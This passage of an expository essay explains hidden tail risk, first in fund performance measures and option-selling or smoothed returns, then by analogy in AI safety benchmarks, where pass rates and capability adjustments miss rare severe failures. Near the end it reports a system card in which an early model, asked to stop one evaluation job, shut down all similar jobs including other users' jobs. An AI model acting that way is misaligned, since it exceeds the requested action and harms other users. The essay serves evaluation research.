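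Maillard's base case has a risk aversion of 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, which is typical of a diversified share portfolio. With these values, normally distributed returns have a cost of risk of 0.54 percentage points a month. Using sets of 50,000 returns built to have a chosen skewness and kurtosis, Maillard found that each unit of negative skewness raises that cost by about 3%, and each unit of excess kurtosis raises it by less than 0.1%. A skewness of −1 therefore lowers the MPPM by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. At this setting, the MPPM ranks funds mainly by mean and variance, as the Sharpe ratio does.

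A series expansion of the formula gives nearly the same figures and shows where they come from. The proportional increase in the cost of risk is roughly

$$-\frac{(\rho-1)^2\,\sigma S}{3\rho} + \frac{(\rho-1)^3\,\sigma^2 K}{12\rho}$$

where $S$ is skewness and $K$ is excess kurtosis. Doubling volatility doubles the skewness term and quadruples the kurtosis term. (Maillard's calculation puts the rise for kurtosis at slightly more than fourfold.) Raising $\rho$ from 3 to 5 increases the effect of each unit of negative skewness from about 2.7% to 6.4% of the cost of risk, and the effect of each unit of kurtosis nearly fivefold.

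There is no agreed value of $\rho$. Maillard places 2 and 3 at the low end of the relevant range, which runs to 10 or more, while most of the estimates Rácz cites lie between 1 and 3. An assessor can penalize tail risk more heavily by choosing a higher value, but this also increases the penalty for ordinary volatility and pushes managers toward cash.

Maillard's skewness values run only from about −2 to 2, and the penalty is large beyond that range. The fund that risks falling 60% behind has a monthly volatility of 6.1%, almost the same as the base case, but its skewness is about −10. Its true penalty for risk is 24 percentage points a year, compared with less than 7 for normal returns with the same volatility. The formula therefore penalizes a real crash severely if the data include it.

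### Why fee contracts cannot screen out mimics

An investor might instead give up on measurement and design a contract that only a skilled manager would accept. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a simple scheme that defeats most such contracts.

An imaginary manager opens a fund with $100 million and promises to beat government debt by 10% a year. The manager sells 111 bets, each paying the buyer $1 million if the stock index rises above a certain level, which has a 10% probability. At a fair price of $100,000 each, the bets bring in $11.1 million. The manager puts all the money into Treasury bills that yield 4%, so the fund can always pay what it owes.

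With probability 90%, the bets expire worthless and the fund is worth about 115.5 million dollars at the end of the year. Otherwise, the buyers collect 111 million dollars and investors keep only the interest. The manager charges the customary 2% of assets and 20% of returns above the benchmark. Repeating the scheme for up to five years brings in expected fees of more than 19 million dollars, and the fund has a 59% chance of closing after five years without a crash.

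The scheme works for any target. To multiply a fund of size $w$ by $g$ relative to its benchmark, the manager sells $gw$ bets that each pay 1 dollar with probability $1 - 1/g$. At fair prices the sales raise $gw - w$, so the fund now holds $gw$, exactly enough to cover every bet. It keeps $gw$ with probability $1/g$ and loses everything otherwise. On average it still has $w$, since the manager has no skill. Repeating this each period reproduces any series of excess returns $g_1, \dots, g_T$ with probability

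$$\frac{1}{g_1 g_2 \cdots g_T}$$

The chance that the mimic survives is high for the returns that investors usually hope for:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reporting makes no difference, because the daily bets needed for a 3% annual gain multiply out to the same probability.

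A mimic who copies a skilled manager's 3% a year for ten years collects at least 74% of that manager's expected fees. The skilled manager delivers 34% more to investors before fees, so the mimic's fees are at least as high relative to what investors receive on average.

Postponing the fee until the tenth year leaves the mimic with the same 74% chance of collecting it. Requiring the manager to invest in the fund does not change the comparison either. The mimic's stake keeps its value on average while the skilled manager's grows by 34%, so the mimic's expected final wealth is again 74% of the skilled manager's. The mimic may also be able to offset the stake's risk with private trades.

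Penalties seem more promising, since a mimic is far more likely to incur one. But a penalty is enforceable only if the manager sets money aside to pay it. A skilled manager could have earned an extra 34 cents on each dollar set aside for ten years, so the contract is worth accepting only if the fee exceeds 34 cents. A mimic loses the dollar with probability 26% and collects the fee with probability 74%, so the mimic's break-even fee is 0.256/0.744, which is also 34 cents. A penalty large enough to deter mimics who care only about expected profit therefore deters skilled managers as well.

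Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, show that clawbacks, which let investors recover a bonus after later losses, also fail unless investors can see the manager's positions and strategy. They conclude more generally that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using past returns alone.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* contrasts this impossibility with the existence of manipulation-proof measures. The two results are compatible because a score can fall without limit, whereas a mimic under a fee contract can lose at most the money set aside. With a risk aversion above 1, a fund that loses everything gets an MPPM of minus infinity, which outweighs any number of good years when the assessor averages over possible records. A contract would need an unlimited penalty to have the same effect.

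### A test that allows for a crash that has not happened

Foster and Young (2012), in *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, take a different approach, asking how impressive a record must be before hidden tail risk stops being a plausible explanation for it. Let $C_t$ be the compound value of 1 dollar in the fund relative to 1 dollar in the benchmark. The test assumes that, without skill, the fund's expected excess return is zero in every period, whatever happened before. Mathematicians call such a sequence of values a martingale, and a fair gambling game is the usual example. If the fund's value also never falls below zero, then

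$$P\left(\max_t C_t \ge C\right) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

To see why, imagine an investor who sells the first time the fund reaches $C$ times its starting value, and otherwise holds it until the record ends. In a fair game, no rule for when to stop changes the expected outcome, so this investor still expects to finish with 1 dollar. Suppose the fund reaches that level with probability $q$. Those cases contribute at least $qC$ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So $qC$ is at most 1, and $q$ is at most $1/C$.

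The argument does not depend on the shape of returns, and it holds even if the manager changes strategy at any time. No one could improve the bound without assuming more, because a mimic who bets everything on multiplying the fund by $C$ succeeds with probability exactly $1/C$.

The fund that gains 1% a month has grown by a factor of 1.82 relative to the risk-free asset after five years without a crash. The test gives a p-value of 1/1.82, or 0.55, which is the largest chance that a manager without skill would do this well. The same sixty monthly returns give an MPPM of 11.9%. The p-value is so high because a manager without skill could produce each 1% gain by taking a 1-in-101 chance of losing everything, and would have a 55% chance of surviving all sixty months. The Conversation's *Using a fund manager?* applies this reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that beat the market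 by 13% a year for four years. The bound for that record is 61%.

Because the test is cautious, even a skilled fund needs a long record to pass it. Significance at the 5% level requires a fund to grow to twenty times its starting value relative to the benchmark, which takes just over 25 years if it beats the benchmark by 1% a month. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) compares a version of the test with the t-test, which divides alpha by its standard error. For Berkshire Hathaway, a holding company with one of the best long records in the stock market, the p-value for 1976 to 2010 was 0.00005 with the t-test and 0.013 with the paper's test. The paper also describes a fake fund that held the S&P 500 and added 2% every six months through hidden bets. Its p-value was below 0.00001 with the t-test and 0.14 with the paper's test.

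Their version uses only the value at the end of the record, because a test that corrects for market exposure can be gamed if it uses the highest value reached. A fund that held twice the market from 1926 to mid-1968, and then bet against the market with the same leverage until 2010, would have had almost no market exposure on average. By mid-1968 it would have grown 226-fold, and a test based on the highest value would have attributed that growth to skill, with a p-value of 0.0044, although it came from leverage in a rising market. The bound on the highest value is still valid when the investor compares the fund directly with its benchmark, as long as a manager without skill cannot expect to beat that benchmark by taking more risk.

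Foster and colleagues recover much of the test's lost power (its chance of detecting a manager who really is skilled) by calculating what the fund's record would have been with borrowed money. For a fund with lognormal returns and known volatility, the best choice of leverage makes the test significant at level $p$ when the result is at least $\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$ standard errors above zero. At the 5% level this threshold is 2.45, compared with 1.64 for the t-test, so the record must be about 2.2 times as long to give an even chance of detecting the same skill. The test's power is below the t-test's by at most 31 percentage points at the 5% level, 28 points at 1% and 25 points at 0.1%.

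Leverage is safe to use in this way only if someone will insure the fund against losing everything within a month. For Berkshire, ordinary options provided that insurance at a small cost. The p-value fell to 0.00095, averaged over five levels of leverage. But Foster and colleagues had chosen Berkshire for its record, and correcting for picking the best of 500 stocks raised the p-value to 0.475. The fake fund could not use leverage because there was no way to insure its returns.

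## Fund records: option selling and smoothed returns in practice

Real market data show how good a crash-prone fund can look, and for how long. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated what it would have earned at actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. They can borrow, trade options and keep their holdings secret.)

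### A simulated option seller

The fund starts with $10 million and follows a mechanical rule. On each monthly expiration date, it sells put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The options expire within three months and have a strike price about 7% below the index. The number it can sell depends on the margin, the collateral that the exchange requires from sellers.

Its first trade was on December 20, 1991, when the index stood at 387.04. The fund sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360 for $4.625 per unit of the index, and each contract covered 100 units. Four weeks later the index had risen to 418.86 and the same options cost only $1.125, which gave the fund a profit of $805,000, or 8.1%. The full record looks like this:

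| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |

Econbrowser, a blog by the economist James Hamilton, applies the last row to a $100 million investment, which would have grown to $2.7 billion in the fund and $367 million in the index. The fund made money in every calendar year.

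Its two worst months were August and September 1998, when Russia's default on its government debt led investors worldwide to move into safer assets. The fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, almost a third of its value over the two months, while the index lost 14%. October and November were its two best months, with gains of 27.0% and 22.8%, and it finished 1998 up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken this recovery as evidence that the fund could survive a crisis.

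The fund could not have survived a much larger fall in the index. Its first 2,300 contracts committed it to buying up to $82.8 million worth of the index at the strike price, but it had only $10 million of capital. If the index had been 19% below its starting level when the options expired, the fund would have lost all its capital, even after counting the premium. The S&P 500 fell by 20% on a single day in October 1987, four years before the record begins.

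The fund grew 7.4 times as much as the index, so by Foster and Young's bound a manager without skill could have had up to a 13.5% chance of doing as well, which is too high to establish skill at the usual 5% level. Jensen's regression makes the manager look skilled, since Lo's summary figures imply a beta just below 1 and an alpha of about 2.3% a month, more than four standard errors above zero. Even the 13.5% may be too low, because the bound assumes that an unskilled manager cannot expect to beat the index, but a leveraged seller of overpriced insurance can expect to beat it without skill.

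### Integral and the Art Institute of Chicago

Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund firm in Dallas, made a similar offer to real investors. Goetzmann and colleagues quote a *Wall Street Journal* account in which its co-founder Conrad Seghers boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". Seghers and officials of the Art Institute of Chicago recalled that the fund guaranteed returns of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets. It would lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. Goetzmann and colleagues infer that the fund had been selling far out-of-the-money puts.

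They put the museum's loss at nearly $43 million, but that may be too high. PLANSPONSOR's *Art Institute Sues Hedge Fund For Losses* reports that when the museum sued, it said that as much as $43 million appeared to be at risk and that one fund holding $23 million of its money had lost up to 90%. ThinkAdvisor's *Art Institute Paints a Smaller Picture for Hedge Funds* (2004) reports that the museum lost most of a $22.5 million investment in a single fund.

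In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, filed in 2004, the SEC alleged that trading in options on the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 cost Integral's three funds more than $10.4 million, about a fifth of their assets, between March and mid-July 2001. It also alleged that Seghers had been overstating the funds' value since June 2000, when more than 90% of the money was in cash. At the end of August 2001, investors read that the funds held $60.7 million, but the true figure was $34.2 million.

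The monthly statements listed no holdings, and the company that prepared them used Seghers's values without checking them. An investor with only the statements could not have distinguished a skilled manager from an option seller or a fraud. Integral is therefore a less clear example of hidden tail risk than the boast about its Sharpe ratio suggests.

### Option-like returns across hedge funds

Many hedge funds have payoffs similar to those of Capital Decimation Partners, though few sell index puts as openly. Merger arbitrage funds, for example, buy shares in takeover targets and profit if the deal closes. Deals fail more often when the stock market drops, so these funds make small gains in ordinary times and large losses in a slump.

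Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, compared hedge fund strategies with a mix of ordinary investments and index options. They found that many equity strategies had payoffs like those from selling a put on the market. They also chose portfolios using CVaR instead of variance, and concluded that the usual mean-variance method underestimates tail risk.

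Lo had found a similar pattern with a simpler method, which fits one slope to the months when the S&P 500 rose and another to the months when it fell. From January 1996 to November 1999, an index of funds that hold shares in emerging markets had a slope of 0.16 in the rising months and 1.49 in the falling months. The funds would have seemed almost independent of the S&P 500 to anyone who looked only at the rising months.

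Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, tested the resemblance more directly by simulating option-selling strategies to match a broad index of hedge fund returns, before fees, from 1996 to 2010. Ordinary regressions gave the funds an alpha of 7% to 10% a year, or 67% to 97% of their return above the risk-free rate. Each simulated strategy sold one S&P 500 put each month and kept the rest of its capital in safe assets. Jurek and Stafford adjusted the leverage until each strategy had the same average return as the hedge funds.

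Four such strategies produced growth paths that look almost identical to that of the hedge fund index, including the losses of 1998 and 2008. They match partly because Jurek and Stafford chose the leverage to match the average. They therefore ran a harder test, setting the strategies with data up to June 2003 and comparing returns from then until the end of 2010. For eleven of twelve indices of funds that trade mainly in shares, the difference in average return was within statistical error. For the twelfth, option selling did better than the funds. Portfolios based on ordinary regressions fell short by 2.1 to 8.8 percentage points a year. In the published version, they extended the data to 2012 and again could not reliably tell hedge fund returns from those of mechanical put selling.

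This does not prove that hedge funds bear the same risk as put sellers. The option strategies explained about 50% of the variation in the index, slightly less than the regression portfolios' 55%. When Jurek and Stafford added put selling to the regressions as a factor, it added no reliable explanatory power. Put selling also poorly matched the returns of funds that trade currencies, commodities or credit.

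There is another difficulty, which matters more for tail risk. Several option strategies fit the same record, but they would do very differently in a crash. Their strikes and leverage give a rough idea of what each would lose if the index fell 30% before the options expired, ignoring the premium:

| Average distance of strike below index | Leverage | Measured beta | Loss in a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
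| 4% | 1.7 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 13% | 3.6 | 0.22 | 70% |

Leverage here means the money needed to cover the worst possible loss, divided by the money the fund puts up. The strategy with the larger crash loss has the lower beta, so it would look safer in a standard regression. Capital Decimation Partners, with leverage of about 7, would lose everything, while Jurek and Stafford's preferred match for the average hedge fund, with leverage of 2, would lose about half.

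The CFA Institute's *Dumb Alpha* (2016) describes another option-selling strategy that closely tracked the hedge fund index until 2011. The strategy used no leverage and a strike about 1% below the underlying index, and its returns were reduced by 2% a year for fees. Joachim Klement, the author, agreed with a reader that choosing the strike to fit the hedge fund index was data mining.

The worst outcomes may also be missing from the data. Lo notes that few databases keep the histories of funds that have shut down, and a fund that crashes is likely to shut down. Jurek and Stafford cite an estimate by Malkiel and Saha that including defunct funds lowered the average annual return for 1996 to 2003 by 4.42 percentage points.

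### How smoothing raises the Sharpe ratio

Return smoothing, the spreading of gains and losses over several reports, often begins with assets that rarely trade. Someone has to estimate their value at the end of each month, and such estimates tend to lag behind what a buyer would actually pay. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, treat the reported return as a weighted average of the true returns in recent months:

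$$R^o_t = \theta_0 R_t + \theta_1 R_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_k R_{t-k}, \qquad \theta_0 + \theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k = 1$$

$R^o_t$ is the return the fund reports for month $t$, and $R_t$ is the true return. The weights $\theta$ lie between 0 and 1. Because they add up to 1, every gain or loss eventually appears in full and the average return does not change. If true returns are independent from month to month, with the same variance $\sigma^2$, then

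$$\mathrm{Var}(R^o_t) = \sigma^2\,(\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2)$$

Suppose a fund reports half of this month's return plus half of last month's. The squared weights sum to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the reported variance is half the true variance. The standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.41, and the Sharpe ratio rises by the same factor. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.8 would appear to have one of 1.13. A 20% loss in an otherwise flat period would show up as two monthly losses of 10%.

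Measured alpha rises too, because half of the fund's response to the market now arrives a month late and Jensen's regression compares returns only within the same month. The measured beta therefore falls by half, and the missing market return shows up as alpha from the manager. For a fund with a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of 1.5% a year, in a market that averages 5% above the risk-free rate, the measured beta would be 0.25 and the measured alpha 2.75%.

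Longer reporting intervals remove most of the effect. With the same half-and-half smoothing, the Sharpe ratio is 41% too high on monthly returns, about 10% on quarterly returns and 2% on annual returns. Jurek and Stafford use quarterly data partly for this reason.

Smoothing can be innocent. In the 2004 version of their paper, Getmansky and colleagues concluded that it most likely occurs because funds hold assets without a readily available market price. The amount of smoothing in their sample of 908 funds varied considerably by strategy. But a manager who sets the value of hard-to-price assets can also delay reporting a loss on purpose, and the resulting returns would fit the same formula.

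### How analysts detect smoothing

A smoothed series has serial correlation, which means that one month's return helps predict the next. In the half-and-half case, consecutive reported returns share half of one true monthly return, and their correlation is 0.5. With weights on two months, the correlation is $\theta_0\theta_1/(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2)$. For true returns that are independent, the standard error of a measured correlation over $T$ months is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives an idea of how long a record the test needs:

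| Share of return reported at once | Sharpe ratio multiplied by | Serial correlation | Months until correlation reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 332 |
| 80% | 1.21 | 0.24 | 72 |
| 70% | 1.31 | 0.36 | 31 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.50 | 16 |

This test can detect heavy smoothing within a year and a half, but a manager could inflate a Sharpe ratio by 10% for decades before it gave a clear result. A positive result also doesn't show whether the manager shifted returns deliberately or only held assets that are hard to price.

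Returns close to zero provide a second clue. A manager who can nudge a valuation has most reason to do so when it would turn a small loss into a gain. If many managers do this, a histogram of their returns will show too few values just below zero and too many just above it. Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found this gap in 2009 in a large database of monthly hedge fund returns. The gap disappeared in the months leading up to an audit, which is hard to explain by skill. But they pooled thousands of returns across funds, and a single fund with sixty monthly returns has too few near zero for a gap to mean much.

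The doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2010, uses the MPPM to look for records that are too good. Rácz gives their approximation of the measure, in which $\bar x$ is the average excess return and $s^2$ its variance:

$$\hat\Theta(\rho) \approx \frac{1}{\Delta t}\left(\bar x + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,s^2\right)$$

The score falls in a straight line as risk aversion $\rho$ increases. The doubt ratio is the value of $\rho$ at which it reaches zero, so that an investor would be just as happy with the risk-free asset. An analyst can find that point from the scores at risk aversions of 2 and 3:

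$$DR = \frac{\hat\Theta(2)}{\hat\Theta(2)-\hat\Theta(3)} + 2 \approx \frac{2\bar x}{s^2} + 1$$

Most estimates of people's risk aversion are in single figures. A doubt ratio of 150 would mean that only an implausibly cautious investor could object to the fund, which suggests that the reported risk is too low. A fund that averages 0.5% a month above the risk-free rate has a doubt ratio of 150 if its monthly standard deviation is about 0.8%. Half-and-half smoothing roughly doubles a high doubt ratio because it halves the variance.

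Brown and colleagues found 34 funds out of 1,710 with doubt ratios significantly above 150. Five other statistical tests for manipulated returns also flagged 27 of the 34. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show how many of the managers had manipulated their returns. The 34 included none of the 125 managed futures funds, which trade mostly in contracts with public prices, and none of the 38 convertible arbitrage funds, whose bonds are often hard to price.

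### What the detectors need

Capital Decimation Partners would pass the doubt ratio test. By the approximation above, its doubt ratio is about 20, compared with about 17 for the S&P 500. Its returns are quite volatile, and its accounts are honest. The test would flag the last section's fund, which gains 1% every month until it falls 60% behind the risk-free rate, before its crash, because a record without variation has an infinite doubt ratio. Once the record includes crashes at their true frequency, the ratio is only about 3. Smoothness tests can therefore expose false or delayed valuations, and some option sellers before a crash, but they do not measure the chance or size of a crash.

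Estimating that chance from returns alone takes far more data than any fund has. Lo considers an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. If an analyst estimates this probability, $p$, by counting how often the event occurs over $T$ years, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. Reducing it to one percentage point requires 0.05 × 0.95/0.01², or 475 years of data. Yet 47% of hedge funds never reach their fifth anniversary, according to *Hedge Funds* (Getmansky, Lee and Lo, 2015).

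Comparisons with option strategies need less data, but the data must include bad months. A down-market slope is estimated only from months when the market fell, so if those falls were all mild, the slope gives no direct evidence about a severe one. In Jurek and Stafford's split sample, regressions fitted to the mostly calm years before mid-2003 left investors unprepared for the losses of 2008. Their put-selling strategies did better because they had an option seller's payoff built in rather than estimated from the calm years.

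A fund's holdings can reveal the danger before any crash, but a list of positions may not be enough. Lo also invented Capital Decimation Partners II, which owns no options. It trades 500 stocks with borrowed money, and its weekly positions in one of them look like those of an investor who buys on dips. When that stock's price fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. These trades reproduce the payoff of selling a put on 10 million shares with a strike of $25. To recognize this, an analyst would have to work out how the fund's positions change with the price and what it would hold after a large fall.

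A stress test estimates a fund's possible losses by revaluing the fund under an imagined or historical crash. The investment firm LJM sold options for a mutual fund and several private funds, which together lost more than a billion dollars in February 2018, according to GARP's *LJM Fund Managers Face CFTC, SEC Charges; Chief Risk Officer Settles*. The SEC alleged that the worst-case loss estimates LJM gave investors were false, and that stress tests based on past markets had projected significantly larger losses, according to *SEC Settles Charges Against Fund Advisers and Portfolio Managers*, a summary by the law firm Vedder Price. LJM's founder, Anthony Caine, denied wrongdoing and said that the firm had fully disclosed the risk. The SEC later obtained final judgments against Caine and another trader, as Knab (2025) reports in *SEC issues final judgments against LJM traders and firms*. If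 the SEC's allegations are right, the danger could be calculated before the crash, but investors did not have the stress-test results.

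## A worked calculation: what a residual of average scores leaves out

In this invented example, two AI models, A and B, are equally capable, so a regression of safety on capability predicts the same safety score, 0.95, for both. A tester gives each model 1,000 prompts and reports the share without a failure. Model A fails mildly on 4% of prompts and never fails severely. Model B fails mildly on 3%, but about once in 100,000 uses it fails severely, doing 10,000 times the harm of a mild failure.

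| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected safety score | 0.96 | 0.96999 |
| Residual | +0.01 | +0.01999 |
| Chance of a severe failure in 1,000 prompts | 0 | 1% |
| Chance of a severe failure in a million uses | 0 | over 99.9% |
| Expected harm per use (mild failure = 1) | 0.04 | 0.13 |

B has the higher residual, so it ranks as the safer model, but it does more than three times as much harm per use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. At that volume, B would fail severely about ten times a day.

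### How little a severe failure changes the score

The chance that B completes 1,000 independent prompts without a severe failure is $0.99999^{1000}$, or about 0.99. In the remaining 1% of tests, the tester finds a severe failure, but a pass rate counts it as one failed prompt. B's score drops by 0.001, the same as for a mild failure, and its residual is still about +0.019.

The severe failure lowers B's expected score by 0.00001. The standard error of a pass rate over 1,000 prompts is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/1000}$, or 0.0062, for A and 0.0054 for B. Both standard errors are more than 500 times larger than the effect of the severe failure. A tester using only the pass rate would need about 290 million prompts to reduce B's standard error to 0.00001. If the tester counted severe failures separately, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 300,000 prompts.

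Even the difference in mild failures is hard to establish with 1,000 prompts. If the two models' failures are independent, B scores higher than A in about 88% of tests. The tester would need about 4,200 prompts per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) similarly calculates that detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520.

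A fund's returns include the full size of any crash, so a long enough record would expose a fund that loses money on average. But a longer test would not help with A and B, because even with unlimited prompts their scores would settle at 0.96 and 0.96999, and B would still rank first.

### Expected harm

To compare the models by harm, multiply each failure rate by the harm that such a failure does:

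$$\text{A: } 0.04 \times 1 = 0.04 \qquad \text{B: } 0.03 \times 1 + 0.00001 \times 10{,}000 = 0.13$$

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a severe failure is 10,000 times as bad as a mild one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the two models are equally harmful. If it is 500 times as bad, B's expected harm is 0.035 and it really is the safer model. People who agree on every failure rate can therefore disagree about which model is safer because they weigh severe failures differently.

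Few benchmarks collect the information needed for this sum. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, is closer to what the example requires because it reports how often a model refuses, how harmful its answers are when it complies, and the resulting expected harm.

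Grading failures by severity makes a severe failure count for more when it appears in a test, but doesn't make it more likely to appear. If the tester weights B's failures by harm, the measured harm is about 0.03 in 99% of tests and about 10 in the other 1%. Only an average over many tests gives the correct figure of 0.13.

### How many clean trials a bound needs

A test without a severe failure still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance that none fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

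$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but can't rule out lower rates.

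By the same rule, 1,000 clean prompts bound the rate of severe failure below about 0.3%, which is 300 times B's actual rate. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials:

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 prompts miss it | Clean trials needed to bound the rate here | Trials needed to estimate the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
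| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 299,572 | 10 million |

The third column is from Kaur. The last uses a formula from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026): a tester needs about $p/\varepsilon^2$ trials to get a standard error of $\varepsilon$. A small standard error matters when comparing models that almost never fail. On one family of arithmetic word problems, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models, both more than 99.9% accurate.

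Existing tests are large enough to detect common failures. Kaur examined eight widely used test sets, and seven have at least the 299 items needed to bound a failure rate below 1%. But the largest has only 2,100 items, and a model that fails once in 100,000 trials would have a 97.9% chance of a clean result on it. Someone who initially thought a model equally likely to resemble A or B would lower their estimate for B only from 50% to 49.7% after 1,000 prompts without a severe failure.

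A test with 300,000 prompts could also reject an acceptable model. If a model's true rate of severe failures is 1 in 200,000, half the target, it still has a 78% chance of at least one severe failure during the test.

These numbers assume independent trials, but many prompts are variations on a template, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the number of prompts required rises from 300,000 to about a million. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation.

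A skilled attacker can get more evidence from far fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. However, the tester must know both success rates, and a hundred attempts that build on one another count as one trial.

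### From test prompts to real use

The example assumes that a model fails as often in use as it does on test prompts. Kaur notes that without some link between the two rates, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Prompts from two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send.

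How often people make a request also affects the harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests in a self-harm category and 84.8% in a sexual content category. In a collection of real conversations, the two made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries. By the formula, an unrefused self-harm request occurs about once in 90,000 queries and an unrefused sexual one about once in 110, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper's own table has a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its inputs.)

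An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% bound in later decisions out of caution may backfire. If the tester entered the bound of 0.3% into the harm calculation, severe failures would add 30 units of harm per use to both A and B. The difference between the models would almost disappear, and a longer test alone could improve either model's score a hundredfold. The paper recommends using any other available information about the rate and keeping the full range of uncertainty.

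### What the capability adjustment adds

The capability adjustment provides no information about severe failures. A and B are equally capable, so the regression subtracts 0.95 from both scores, and their residuals differ by the same amount as their raw scores. For models of different ability, the amount subtracted depends on their scores on capability benchmarks, which do not test for severe failures.

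The adjustment can also remove information about how much harm a model does. Suppose a tester knows each model's expected harm from severe failures, and the trend across a panel of models is 0.06 + 0.015$C$, where $C$ is the capability score. A strong model with a capability score of 4 has a predicted harm of 0.12. If its actual harm is 0.10, it is 0.02 better than predicted. A weak model with a capability score of −3 has a predicted harm of 0.015. If its actual harm is 0.02, it is 0.005 worse than predicted. The strong model ranks above the weak one after adjustment, even though it does five times as much harm.

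Harm may well rise with capability in this way. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage if used maliciously. *HarmProfile* (2026) found that models with higher LMArena ratings tended to produce more severe and more varied harmful content.

Anthropic described a similar pattern in the system card, or test report, for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). It called the model its best-aligned release by a significant margin, but thought it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. The model took reckless actions less often than its predecessors, but the consequences were more dramatic. For example, when a researcher asked an early version to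 stop one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs, including other users'.

Anthropic attributed the risk to greater capability and the new uses it allowed, rather than to worse alignment. If other developers' models follow the same pattern, regressing harm on capability would remove much of this risk from the score. However, the most severe incidents all involved early versions, and Anthropic believed later training had greatly improved the final model.

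The size of the effect depends on what the test measures. A linear regression removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation with capability:

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −0.81 | 66% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 | 74% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 | 77% |
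| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, 21 models | −0.44 | 19% |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, 40 models | −0.16 | 3% |
| Avoiding risky actions (*PropensityBench*) | 0.10 | 1% |

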